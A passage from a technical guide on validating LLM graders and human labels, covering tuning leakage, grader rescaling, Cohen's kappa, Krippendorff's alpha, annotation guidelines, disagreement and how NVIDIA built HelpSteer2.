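TASTE also shows that keeping only clear cases can leave few examples. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. For proposals written for the same prompt, judgements agreed with those of researchers outside the discussion 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement was 68% for strongly confident judgements made after discussion. Adding the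 two-point gap raised it to 83% but left fewer than 20 pairs, so the benchmark also compares proposals written for different prompts.

The filter makes the labels more reliable, but the benchmark then provides little evidence about close decisions. Even the confident judgements were quick. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which matches the published schedule.

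### Tuning and testing on the same labels

Choosing the prompt that scores highest on the gold set makes its score there overstate its true accuracy. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt all have a true accuracy of 85%, and the developer tries them on the same 100 replies. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 92% on average. Real versions share many errors, so the inflation is smaller. With a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, the best will average about 88%. Reading the mistakes can add to the inflation, because the developer may write an instruction that fixes the score for one reply and helps with no others.

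The cleanest remedy is for the developer to set aside a test set before writing the first prompt and use it only once, at the end. If they revise the prompt because the result is disappointing, the test set has become tuning data.

When labels are few, setting some aside for testing leaves too few for fitting, and cross-validation makes better use of them. A developer with 200 labels can divide them into five groups of 40, fit the weights on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has served as the test. This gives 200 test results, each from a model that was not fitted to the item being tested. But in each round the developer has to repeat every step that uses labels, including choosing the criteria. A program can do this easily, but a person who has read all 200 replies can't forget them, so cross-validating only the weights does not correct for a prompt that person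 revised by hand.

Related examples also have to stay on the same side of the split. If two pairs share a proposal, putting one in the training set and the other in the test set reveals part of the answer. Baig and colleagues gave language models labelled examples from one set of prompts and tested the models on another. But the same ten researchers had labelled both sets, and the models' written justifications often relied on which techniques particular researchers liked, which would not help predict anyone else's views.

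Fresh labels are the best remedy once a gold set has been used through many prompt revisions. Labelling a random sample of recent replies after the prompt is final also shows whether the grader still works on current user requests.

### Too few labels to rescale a grader

Sometimes a developer would do better not to adjust the grader. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, rescaled two specially trained graders' scores for answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. For each of four criteria, they fitted a slope and a constant to a small number of human-scored items, then measured how well the rescaled scores correlated with human scores on the remaining items. They repeated this with 500 random samples of each size.

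| Human-scored items used | Grader based on Sarvam-M | Grader based on Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |
| No rescaling | 0.136 | 0.154 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that rescaling hurts with fewer than about 40 to 80 items, but in their results the Sarvam-M grader's correlation was still slightly below its original level at 80 items, and the Gemma 3 grader's never returned to its original level.

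This seems to conflict with Maia Polo and colleagues, who improved graders with as few as 20 labels. One reason is that they measured accuracy and calibration, which a change of scale can improve even if the ranking stays the same. Another is that the graders in the health experiment agreed very weakly with people. If the true correlation is 0.14, a line fitted to 20 items slopes the wrong way about a quarter of the time, and rescaling then reverses the grader's ranking on that criterion. With a true correlation of 0.6, this would almost never happen. The threshold of 40 to 80 items is therefore not a general rule, and a developer should compare the rescaled and original scores on held-out labels.

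In the same study, human ratings were more useful as examples in the prompt than for rescaling scores. The untrained Sarvam-M's scores had a correlation of 0.106 with human scores. Including up to three rated answers per language and criterion in its prompt, at most 36 ratings in all, raised this to 0.184, more than rescaling its trained version with 160 items achieved. The grader still accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the human scores.

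## Measuring agreement between annotators

The tests in the last section rely on the human labels being correct. The usual way to check this is to have two or more people label the same examples independently and measure how closely they agree.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of examples that both annotators label the same way. It can mislead when one label is rare, just as a grader that never reports a rare fault can still have high accuracy. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, the medical statistician Bland gives an example in which one observer answers "no" for 80 of 100 subjects and another answers "no" for all of them, so they agree 80% of the time.

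### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two unrelated annotators would reach by luck:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own rate of "yes" and "no" but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. In Bland's example it is 0. Kappa suits two annotators and labels with no natural order.

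Suppose two annotators check 100 replies for a common fault and another 100 for a rare one.

| | Common fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 2 |
| Both say no | 45 | 88 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 95% interval | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.22 to 0.68 |

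For the rare fault, each annotator says "yes" to 7 replies and "no" to 93, so chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87. That leaves only 0.13 for the annotators to earn, and they earn 0.03 of it. The intervals come from the simple standard error that Bland gives:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / (n(1 − pₑ)²))

This formula treats pₑ as known exactly. A fuller formula, which allows for the error in pₑ, narrows the second interval to between −0.09 and 0.56. With either formula, a developer can learn very little from a single kappa for a rare fault at this sample size. An interval of plus or minus 0.1 would require about 140 replies for the common fault and between 1,000 and 2,000 for the rare one, depending on the formula.

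The two columns could come from the same pair of people working equally well. Bland derives kappa for annotators who make independent mistakes and are right with probability q, whatever the true label:

κ = π(1 − π) / (π(1 − π) + q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²)

where π is the true share of "yes" cases. If both annotators are right 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of replies at any value of π. But kappa is 0.81 when half the replies have the fault and 0.25 when 2% do, and the expected counts match the table almost exactly.

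The low kappa is a useful warning for a gold set, although many users of kappa find it unfair because the annotators are no less accurate in the second case. With a 2% fault and a 5% error rate, only about two of each annotator's seven "yes" labels are right. The 90% agreement comes almost entirely from the easy "no" cases. The annotators agreed on two of the 12 replies that at least one of them flagged.

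Kappa therefore also depends on the sample. A developer who fills half the gold set with lectures, as the last section recommends for finding mistakes, might report a kappa of 0.81, while the same annotators would get 0.25 on a random sample of refusals. Any report of kappa should include how the examples were chosen and, ideally, the four counts.

### Ordered scales, several annotators and missing labels

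On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, but ordinary kappa counts both simply as disagreements. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each one by the square of the distance:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(i − j)²·oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²·eᵢⱼ

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of examples that the first annotator rated i and the second rated j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Wang and colleagues used this measure for the five ratings in HelpSteer2.

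Suppose two annotators rate 120 replies from 1 to 3. Each uses every rating 40 times, and they agree on 80 replies. Chance agreement is one third, so ordinary kappa is 0.50. With quadratic weights, kappa is 0.75 if all 40 disagreements are one step apart, and 0 if every disagreement pairs a 1 with a 3. Weights are useful because they capture this difference, but they also make the result harder to judge, since a weighted 0.75 and an unweighted 0.75 describe quite different amounts of agreement. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted measures may suit many annotation tasks better than the usual kappas, but warn that their values are even harder to interpret.

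Both kappas need two annotators who have labelled everything. Labelling projects often have a larger pool, with a different few people on each example, as in the conversations that Hashemi and colleagues collected. Krippendorff's alpha handles this case:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same example, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole pool. The developer chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered labels it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numerical ratings it is the squared difference. On an example with m labels, the calculation compares each label with the other m − 1 and weights the comparisons so that every label counts once. It excludes examples with only one label.

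*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four observers and 12 items in which 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. One item has only one label, which leaves 40 labels to compare. If the five label values are treated as names, the observed disagreement is 0.20 and the expected disagreement is 0.78, so alpha is 0.743. Alpha is 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as equally spaced numbers. A developer should choose how to treat the labels before seeing the results.

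Alpha is still affected by how rare a fault is. It is 0.80 and 0.24 for the two faults in the table. Differences in strictness lower alpha more than Cohen's kappa, because alpha estimates chance agreement from all the annotators' labels together. Suppose one annotator says "yes" to 50 replies out of 100, and a stricter one says "yes" to only 20 of those 50 and to none of the others. Cohen's kappa, which uses each annotator's own rate of "yes" labels, is 0.40, while alpha is 0.34.

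### The same raw agreement, different kappas

Raw agreement and kappa also differ when researchers compare language-model graders with people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. Its reward was the share of rubric items that a grader considered satisfied. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts on each goal. Three language models made the same comparisons.

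| Grader | Agreement with the expert majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% ± 9.4 | 0.44 ± 0.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.9% ± 9.2 | 0.27 ± 0.23 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 50.0% ± 10.6 | 0.08 ± 0.16 |

GPT-5 and Gemini have almost the same raw agreement with the experts, but their kappas differ by 0.17. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgements, so a grader that always chose it would agree with them roughly 70% of the time and have a kappa of 0. Gemini came closer to doing that, choosing the trained model's plan in 80% of comparisons on the full test set, while GPT-5 chose it in 62%. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 64% for Gemini and 56% for GPT-5. The error margins are wide enough that the difference in kappa could be luck.

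The pattern is clearer on single questions. When asked which plan would lead to better research outcomes, Gemini agreed with the experts 75.6% of the time (kappa 0.01) and GPT-5 agreed 78.6% of the time (kappa 0.41). When asked which plan better addressed the requirements, Claude agreed with the experts 78% of the time (kappa −0.09). The experts had favoured the trained model on that question 77% of the time.

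The experts' preferences were noisy too. All three preferred the same plan on only 33 of the 100 goals. If each had independently picked the trained model's plan with a probability of 70%, all three would have agreed on about 37. This comparison is rough, because an expert could give both plans the same score, but it suggests that the experts often disagreed. Some of a grader's disagreement with the majority therefore comes from noise in the expert labels rather than from grader error.

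Experts and graders also judged whether each plan satisfied the items in its rubric, and here the graders were far stricter. They agreed with the expert majority 89% to 98% of the time when it considered an item violated, but only 22% to 49% of the time when it considered an item satisfied. Goel and colleagues attribute this to differences in how partly satisfied items were judged. The experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it at all, whereas under the study's grading procedure an item fails if the relevant part of the plan breaks any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and well justified.

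GPT-5's kappa on the trained model's items was only 0.10, but its separate acceptance rates show that its verdicts were informative. It accepted 29% of the items that the experts accepted and 5% of those they rejected. Combined with its overall agreement of 39.7%, these rates imply that the experts would agree with about 97% of its "satisfied" verdicts but only a fifth of its "violated" ones. A developer could use such a grader to confirm that a plan meets a requirement, but not to find faults. Fixing this requires settling what "satisfied" means, which collecting more labels under the old wording would not do.

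### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Agreement is "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example.

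In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients' records into four levels of certainty about a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients. The kappas were 0.21 and 0.30. Both count as "fair" on the scale, even though the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients in each group. Bland prefers the statistician Douglas Altman's version, which has the same boundaries but labels the lowest band "poor" and the highest "very good".

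Krippendorff's customary limits for alpha are stricter. Under them, researchers should rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. These limits started as the working policy of a 1960s study of television, and other researchers adopted them.

A fixed boundary means different things for different datasets, because the statistics depend on more than the annotators' accuracy. The pair who are right 95% of the time would be "almost perfect" on a common fault and "fair" on a rare one. Kappa also depends on the number of labels. If annotators are right 85% of the time, the labels are equally common and mistakes are spread evenly, kappa is 0.49 ("moderate") with two labels and 0.69 ("substantial") with ten. Bland says that good agreement depends on what the labels are for. A developer who only wants to rank two versions of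 a chatbot can average out many random errors, but one who wants to block dangerous replies needs every "yes" to be reliable.

### One figure for each criterion

Developers should report agreement separately for every criterion in a rubric, because an average can hide a criterion with low agreement. If nine criteria have a kappa of 0.80 and the tenth has 0.10, the average is still 0.73. The tenth criterion may also have the largest weight.

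Pooling the labels of all criteria into one table before computing kappa is worse than averaging the kappas of the separate criteria. Suppose 95% of replies meet one criterion and 5% meet another, and two annotators who know these rates guess at those rates without reading the replies. On each criterion they agree 90.5% of the time, which is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. In the pooled table, each annotator has said "yes" to half the items, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.81, even though the annotators know only how often each criterion is met.

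Ranking criteria by raw agreement can also mislead a developer about which ones graders apply least consistently. When Goel and colleagues compared their graders with each other, agreement on whether a plan had ethical problems was between 90% and 95%, but kappa was only 0.18 to 0.25, because hardly any plans had such problems. Agreement was lower, at 80% to 84%, on whether a plan covered everything the rubric item asked for, but kappa was higher, at 0.57 to 0.63.

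Agreement can also vary by type of task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the average human score overall, 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics.

Reports of agreement also need to distinguish one annotator from an average of several. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had people rate one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. For a single rater it was 0.55 on accuracy and 0.49 on both nuance and coherence. For the average of three raters it was 0.78, 0.74 and 0.74. The increase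 follows a standard formula:

reliability of the average of m raters = m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. Both sets of figures are legitimate, but the higher one applies only if the gold label is an average. It would flatter a dataset in which three people had split the items between them.

### What agreement cannot show

*Assessing the Reporting of Reliability in Published Content Analyses*, a survey of studies from 1985 to 2010, calls reliability a precondition for validity, meaning that labels must be reproducible before they can measure what they are supposed to. But reliable labels can still be wrong. If two annotators both believe that any refusal longer than two sentences is a lecture, they can reach a kappa of 1 while mislabelling every long, polite refusal. Adding a third annotator with the same training would not correct the mistake.

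Annotators can also agree closely on a criterion because it is trivial. Anyone can see whether a reply contains a bulleted list, so if half the replies do, kappa will be close to 1, but the presence of a list may have nothing to do with quality. Other criteria are trivial because nearly everything passes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the grader Han and colleagues tested, gave the top score for coherence to 59 of the 60 interpretations that people also rated. Two such graders would agree on almost every item but distinguish almost none. Han and colleagues nevertheless call coherence the measure that best matched the overall human ratings, based on a correlation across only five models that was not statistically significant.

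Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, ranks one coder's consistency over time as the weakest evidence of reliability, agreement between coders as stronger, and accuracy against a trusted standard as the strongest. Trusted standards are rare, so most projects measure agreement between coders instead.

Agreement between repeated scores from the same grader is the weakest kind of evidence, and language models produce it very easily. A model with little randomness in its settings repeats its errors as consistently as its correct judgements. Tiwari ran each grader three times on every answer. Llama gave exactly the same score each time for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Llama was nevertheless less accurate. It overrated the answers by 23 points on average, compared with 10 for Qwen, and Qwen's correlation with people was slightly higher, at 0.34.

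The two graders also correlated more with each other (0.53) than either did with people. Tiwari's nine human raters agree unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.97, far above what Han and colleagues found, so this dataset may not be typical. But Goel and colleagues' graders also agreed more with each other (kappas of 0.37 to 0.42 on rubric items) than with the experts (0.10 to 0.25 on a smaller set of plans). Replacing a second annotator with a second language model can therefore make labels look more trustworthy than they are.

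Han and colleagues' examples show that a grader and a group of people can apply different standards to criteria with similar names. One model interpreted an interviewer's remark, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", as astonishment. People gave this interpretation an average of 4.9 out of 5, but the grader gave it 2 for faithfulness because it added information not explicitly stated. A model interpreted another speaker's remark, which included the words "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", as a description of long experience in education. The grader gave that interpretation 5, and people gave it 2.2.

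## Running the labelling, from guidelines to final labels

Annotators on the same project can also differ like this, each applying their own standard. Before recruiting anyone, a developer has to decide whether to treat such differences as errors or as information the dataset should record.

### One standard or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of labelling. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply the single standard set by the guidelines, whatever they personally think. In descriptive labelling, they give their own opinions, as in a survey. A company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

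Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement means that an annotator made a mistake or the guidelines were unclear, and the developer can fix either. Under descriptive instructions, a low kappa may mean just that annotators hold different views, or that they were careless, and the developer can't tell which from the labels alone.

Röttger and colleagues split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators.

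| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking annotators about criteria increased agreement only when they had detailed guidelines. Annotators given only a short definition agreed no more than people asked for their opinions, probably because they were also relying on their own opinions. The experiment measured only agreement, so it doesn't show that the detailed guidelines defined the labels correctly.

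Descriptive labelling also takes many more people than applying a policy, which three annotators can do. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on a single item requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators, and they cite a project that collected labels from 641 people for 15 texts.

### Eight steps to a single standard

Most rubrics need prescriptive labels. A developer can collect them as follows:

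1. Define each criterion in a sentence or two, with examples that just meet it and examples that just miss it.
2. Ask someone who knows the subject, and did not write the draft, to check it.
3. Have at least two annotators label the same pilot set without seeing each other's labels. Include replies near the boundary.
4. Read every disagreement and work out its cause.
5. Revise the guidelines and repeat the pilot until new disagreements no longer lead to changes.
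6. Freeze the guidelines and label the whole dataset, including any pilot replies that will stay in it.
7. Adjudicate the remaining disagreements, and store the original labels next to the final ones.
8. Some weeks later, mix a sample of labelled replies back into the work to see whether annotators still label them the same way.

For step 4, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) suggests asking whether the disagreement came from the task's design, ambiguous instructions or a real difference in personal judgement. Only the first two require a revision. Each new round of the pilot should use fresh replies, because annotators will remember what they decided about the old ones.

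Adjudication can be a majority vote, a discussion or a ruling by another person. A vote takes little effort, but it lets two annotators who misread a rule outvote one who read it correctly. Discussion brings out people's reasons, although in *TASTE* discussion alone did not bring researchers' judgements closer to their colleagues'. An expert's ruling works well if it is based on the guidelines rather than the expert's own preferences. If the guidelines don't settle the case, the expert has found a gap, and closing it after the freeze means relabelling every reply it affects. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a method in which annotators record the guideline they applied to each item. This record lets a developer find the affected replies without rereading the whole dataset.

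Drift, the gradual change in how annotators apply a rule, is hard to detect from agreement alone. If an annotator matches the final labels on 45 of 50 replies in the first month and 40 of 50 in the third, the drop could easily be luck. The direction of the changes is more informative. Suppose ten labels have changed, nine of them from "no" to "yes". If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the annotator has probably become stricter.

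### Rewriting "judgmental"

Take the criterion "The refusal is judgmental", and suppose that two annotators label these four replies in a pilot:

| Reply | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | No | No |
| "I can't help with that, because it's illegal." | No | Yes |
| "I can't help with that. Please think of the people you could hurt." | Yes | No |
| "I can't help with that. It's troubling that you would ask." | Yes | Yes |

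When asked, the second annotator explains that mentioning the law accuses the user of a crime, whereas a plea to think of others is only kind. The first sees the law as a neutral reason and the plea as a lecture. Both readings are sensible, so the developer has to choose. If the developer sides with the first annotator, the new version might read:

"Mark yes if the reply criticises the user's character, motives or values, or urges the user to reconsider them. A neutral reason for refusing, such as the law or a safety rule, does not count."

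The second and third replies become the examples, one on each side of the line. The other two would be poor examples because nobody disagreed about them. The next pilot will probably turn up new difficult replies, such as "I won't help you break the law", which gives a legal reason in an accusing tone.

Numbers can make a criterion even more definite. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI investment advisers on simulated investors, and part of the work is judging whether an investor's remarks fit the account. The guidelines count a claim of good returns as a contradiction when the portfolio has lost at least 3% over 20 trading days or 5% over three months. An investor gets the top score for realism (seeming like a real person) only if it states at least two preferences or constraints and moves the conversation forward at least twice.

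The second rule is riskier, because real people are sometimes terse. Kraus and Kroll warn against definitions so rigid that they lose the meaning of the concept. In their example, UCLA researchers intent on high agreement sorted television programmes by violence and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have accepted.

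### Trying the guidelines on newcomers

People who have discussed a pilot for weeks may share an understanding that never got into the written guidelines. ShiJianBench drafted guidelines with example conversations, had experts in the field revise them, and ran blind pilots with two annotators until agreement was stable. The annotators then labelled the full set, and experts settled the disagreements. To test for unwritten understanding, two people who had taken no part in writing the guidelines labelled about a tenth of the data. The grader, GPT-4o, judged the same conversations as the experts.

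| Criterion | Original annotators | Newcomers | GPT-4o and final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's logic | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Investor's realism | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Adviser's compliance | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Adviser's accuracy | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Adviser's personalisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first and last columns are quadratic-weighted kappas. On four of the five criteria, the newcomers agreed about as well as the original pair or better. On personalisation, kappa fell from 0.93 to 0.74, which suggests that the original annotators relied partly on something the guidelines left out. The samples were small, with only 30 conversations for the two investor criteria. Gong and colleagues also don't specify whether the newcomers' kappas measure agreement with each other or with the final labels. Agreement with the final labels would be more useful, because two newcomers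 could agree with each other by making the same mistake.

GPT-4o's 0.89 on logic is higher than the human figure of 0.75, but the researchers refined its prompt on the same 300 conversations they used to test it. The final labels should also contain fewer careless mistakes than one person's labels, which makes them easier to match.

### Disagreements worth keeping

Some disagreements remain after every revision. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had compared the same pairs of responses. Even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference or none, annotators preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and assigned causes, sometimes more than one to a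 pair. The table lists the most common causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

One prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database software. In one response the chatbot described itself as a reliable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and training annotators would not show them which one the user meant.

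Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. The exact share due to each cause is less certain, because the researchers inferred the causes without asking the annotators. For example, a difference in length between two responses doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement. The researchers also agreed only moderately among themselves, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

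If the developer has a policy on the matter, such as a preferred length, they can resolve the disagreement by adding it to the guidelines. If not, it can be better to keep the spread of labels. A response rated 0, 0, 4 and 4 has the same average as one that all four labellers rate a middling 2, but only the first divides opinion. The spread is useful when the developer would treat the two cases differently, for example by having the chatbot ask what the user meant, or by leaving divisive prompts out of a general test. It is much less useful for a rule such as "contains a phone number", where disagreement is almost always a mistake.

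Graders tend to hide these divisions. On MultiPref, a language model used as a judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people disagreed over two refusals, only one of which criticised the user, the judge chose the critical one 65% of the time and the other 25%. Mu and colleagues' rules penalise criticising the user, so a grader without a written criterion can reward behaviour that a developer wants to remove.

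Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict how widely ratings would vary. Given one pair that raters disagreed on and one they agreed on, their best model identified the disputed pair 65% of the time, while ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance. The best model is useful for finding prompts to review but too inaccurate to replace asking several people.

### Single ratings and pairwise choices

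Developers often prefer pairwise choices because they believe people find comparing easier than rating. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this with 33 annotators. They rated both responses to 720 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between them. Agreement was similar, with weighted kappas of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices that included how much better the preferred response was.

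However, an annotator's choice matched the order of their own ratings only 60% of the time, counting ties as a separate answer. The disputed items also differed between formats, with only 25% overlap, so an item that looks ambiguous in one format may be easy in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev had deliberately left "quality" undefined, and detailed guidelines might have made the results more consistent across formats.

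Ratings and choices matched much better in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which added pairwise choices to HelpSteer2. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference, compared with 0.55 in the other study. The correlation was probably higher because annotators rated the responses immediately before choosing, and because the researchers removed outliers and averaged several people's answers. Choices still added detail, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

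Whether the labels were ratings or choices hardly mattered for training a reward model, as long as the training used all the information in them. On the benchmark RewardBench, a model trained on ratings scored 93.0%. One trained on choices scored 92.7% when the training gave strong preferences more weight, and 91.5% when it ignored their strength. Training on ratings first and choices second gave 93.7%.

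Testing a rubric's grader requires labels for single responses, because the grader decides whether a single response meets a criterion. Pairwise choices are better suited to fitting the rubric's weights, since they show which trade-offs people accept.

The labelling software can also affect the result. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six trained annotators a new interface with easier-to-read text and a tool for highlighting words. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered with practice to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The experiment can't show whether the new interface was worse, because the annotators had used the old one for six months and the task changed at the same time, from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the best as they wished.

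All six annotators said the highlighting tool was useful, although one had never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people may praise a tool to please their employer. A developer who wants to improve an interface should change one thing at a time and check how annotators actually use it.

### How NVIDIA collected HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2 is one of the best-documented labelling projects. NVIDIA hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI. Three people first rated each response on the five attributes, from helpfulness to verbosity, on a scale of 0 to 4. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. On average, each response had 3.41 annotators.

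The guidelines defined every point on each scale and gave rated examples. In one, the user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The reply "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3 and 2. Annotators rated both responses to a prompt one after the other, which made it easier to score them consistently.

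Agreement was poor at first. Wang and colleagues then clarified difficult cases with Scale AI, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. At least two people reviewed each annotation. Scale AI removed the work of annotators it did not trust or who often disagreed with others, and only the three annotations closest to each other were kept for each response. The researchers then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response were more than two points apart. In total, they and Scale AI discarded roughly half of all annotations.

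| Rating | Kappa at first | Gain from improvements | Gain from dropping disputed prompts | Final kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 | 0.548 |

Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791, partly through better labelling and partly through selection. The first gain reflects both, since it includes clearer guidelines and the removal of outlying ratings. The second came only from selection, because nobody relabelled anything. That selection used only the helpfulness ratings, and kappa rose by about 0.08 for helpfulness and the closely related correctness, but by only 0.01 for complexity and verbosity.

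Selecting replies by how closely raters agree can produce a respectable kappa even from worthless labels. Suppose three people rate replies from 0 to 4 at random, so their kappa is 0. A developer who keeps only the replies on which all three ratings fall within two points of each other will keep 52% of them, and the quadratic-weighted kappa on those replies will be 0.50.

The pairwise version of the dataset shows the effect of selection more clearly. Raw kappa was 0.489. Keeping the three closest annotations and dropping disputed pairs raised it to 0.843, and dropping pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. Dsouza and Kovatchev's kappas also rose above 0.70 when they removed the 10% to 13% of items with the largest disagreements. Such filtering removes mistakes, but also the close calls and matters of taste that Zhang and colleagues describe. The final kappa therefore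 doesn't predict how well a new annotator would agree on a new reply. To measure that, a developer needs fresh labels on a random sample, with none removed.

The dataset took a lot of human work for its size. It contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and three annotations per response make about 64,000 annotations. If these are half of what people produced, the total was about 128,000 annotations, or 640,000 separate ratings, not counting the reviews.

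### The 2024 benchmark result and what followed

HelpSteer2 drew attention because reward models trained on it performed well. The table compares versions of Llama 3 70B on the 2,985 pairs of responses in RewardBench.

| Training data for the reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 10,000 pairs | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant, over 160,000 messages | 79.1% |
| None (the chat version of Llama 3 70B) | 76.0% |
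| HH-RLHF, over 160,000 comparisons | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer, over 37,000 rated responses | 66.1% |

The model trained on HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, did worse than the chat version of Llama with no reward training. The original HelpSteer came last. It used the same five ratings as its successor, but with one annotator per response.

Careful labelling probably explains much of the 15-point lead over HH-RLHF, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. HelpSteer2's responses came from stronger and more varied models. Its reward model also produced five scores, and Wang and colleagues searched for the weights on those scores that worked best on RewardBench itself. That search inflates the 88.8%, but it is unlikely to account for most of the gap, because the same group later reached 93.0% with a newer Llama trained on the helpfulness rating alone. The model trained on HH-RLHF was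 ahead by 68.8% to 66.5% on a separate group of older tests, which includes some of HH-RLHF's own test data.

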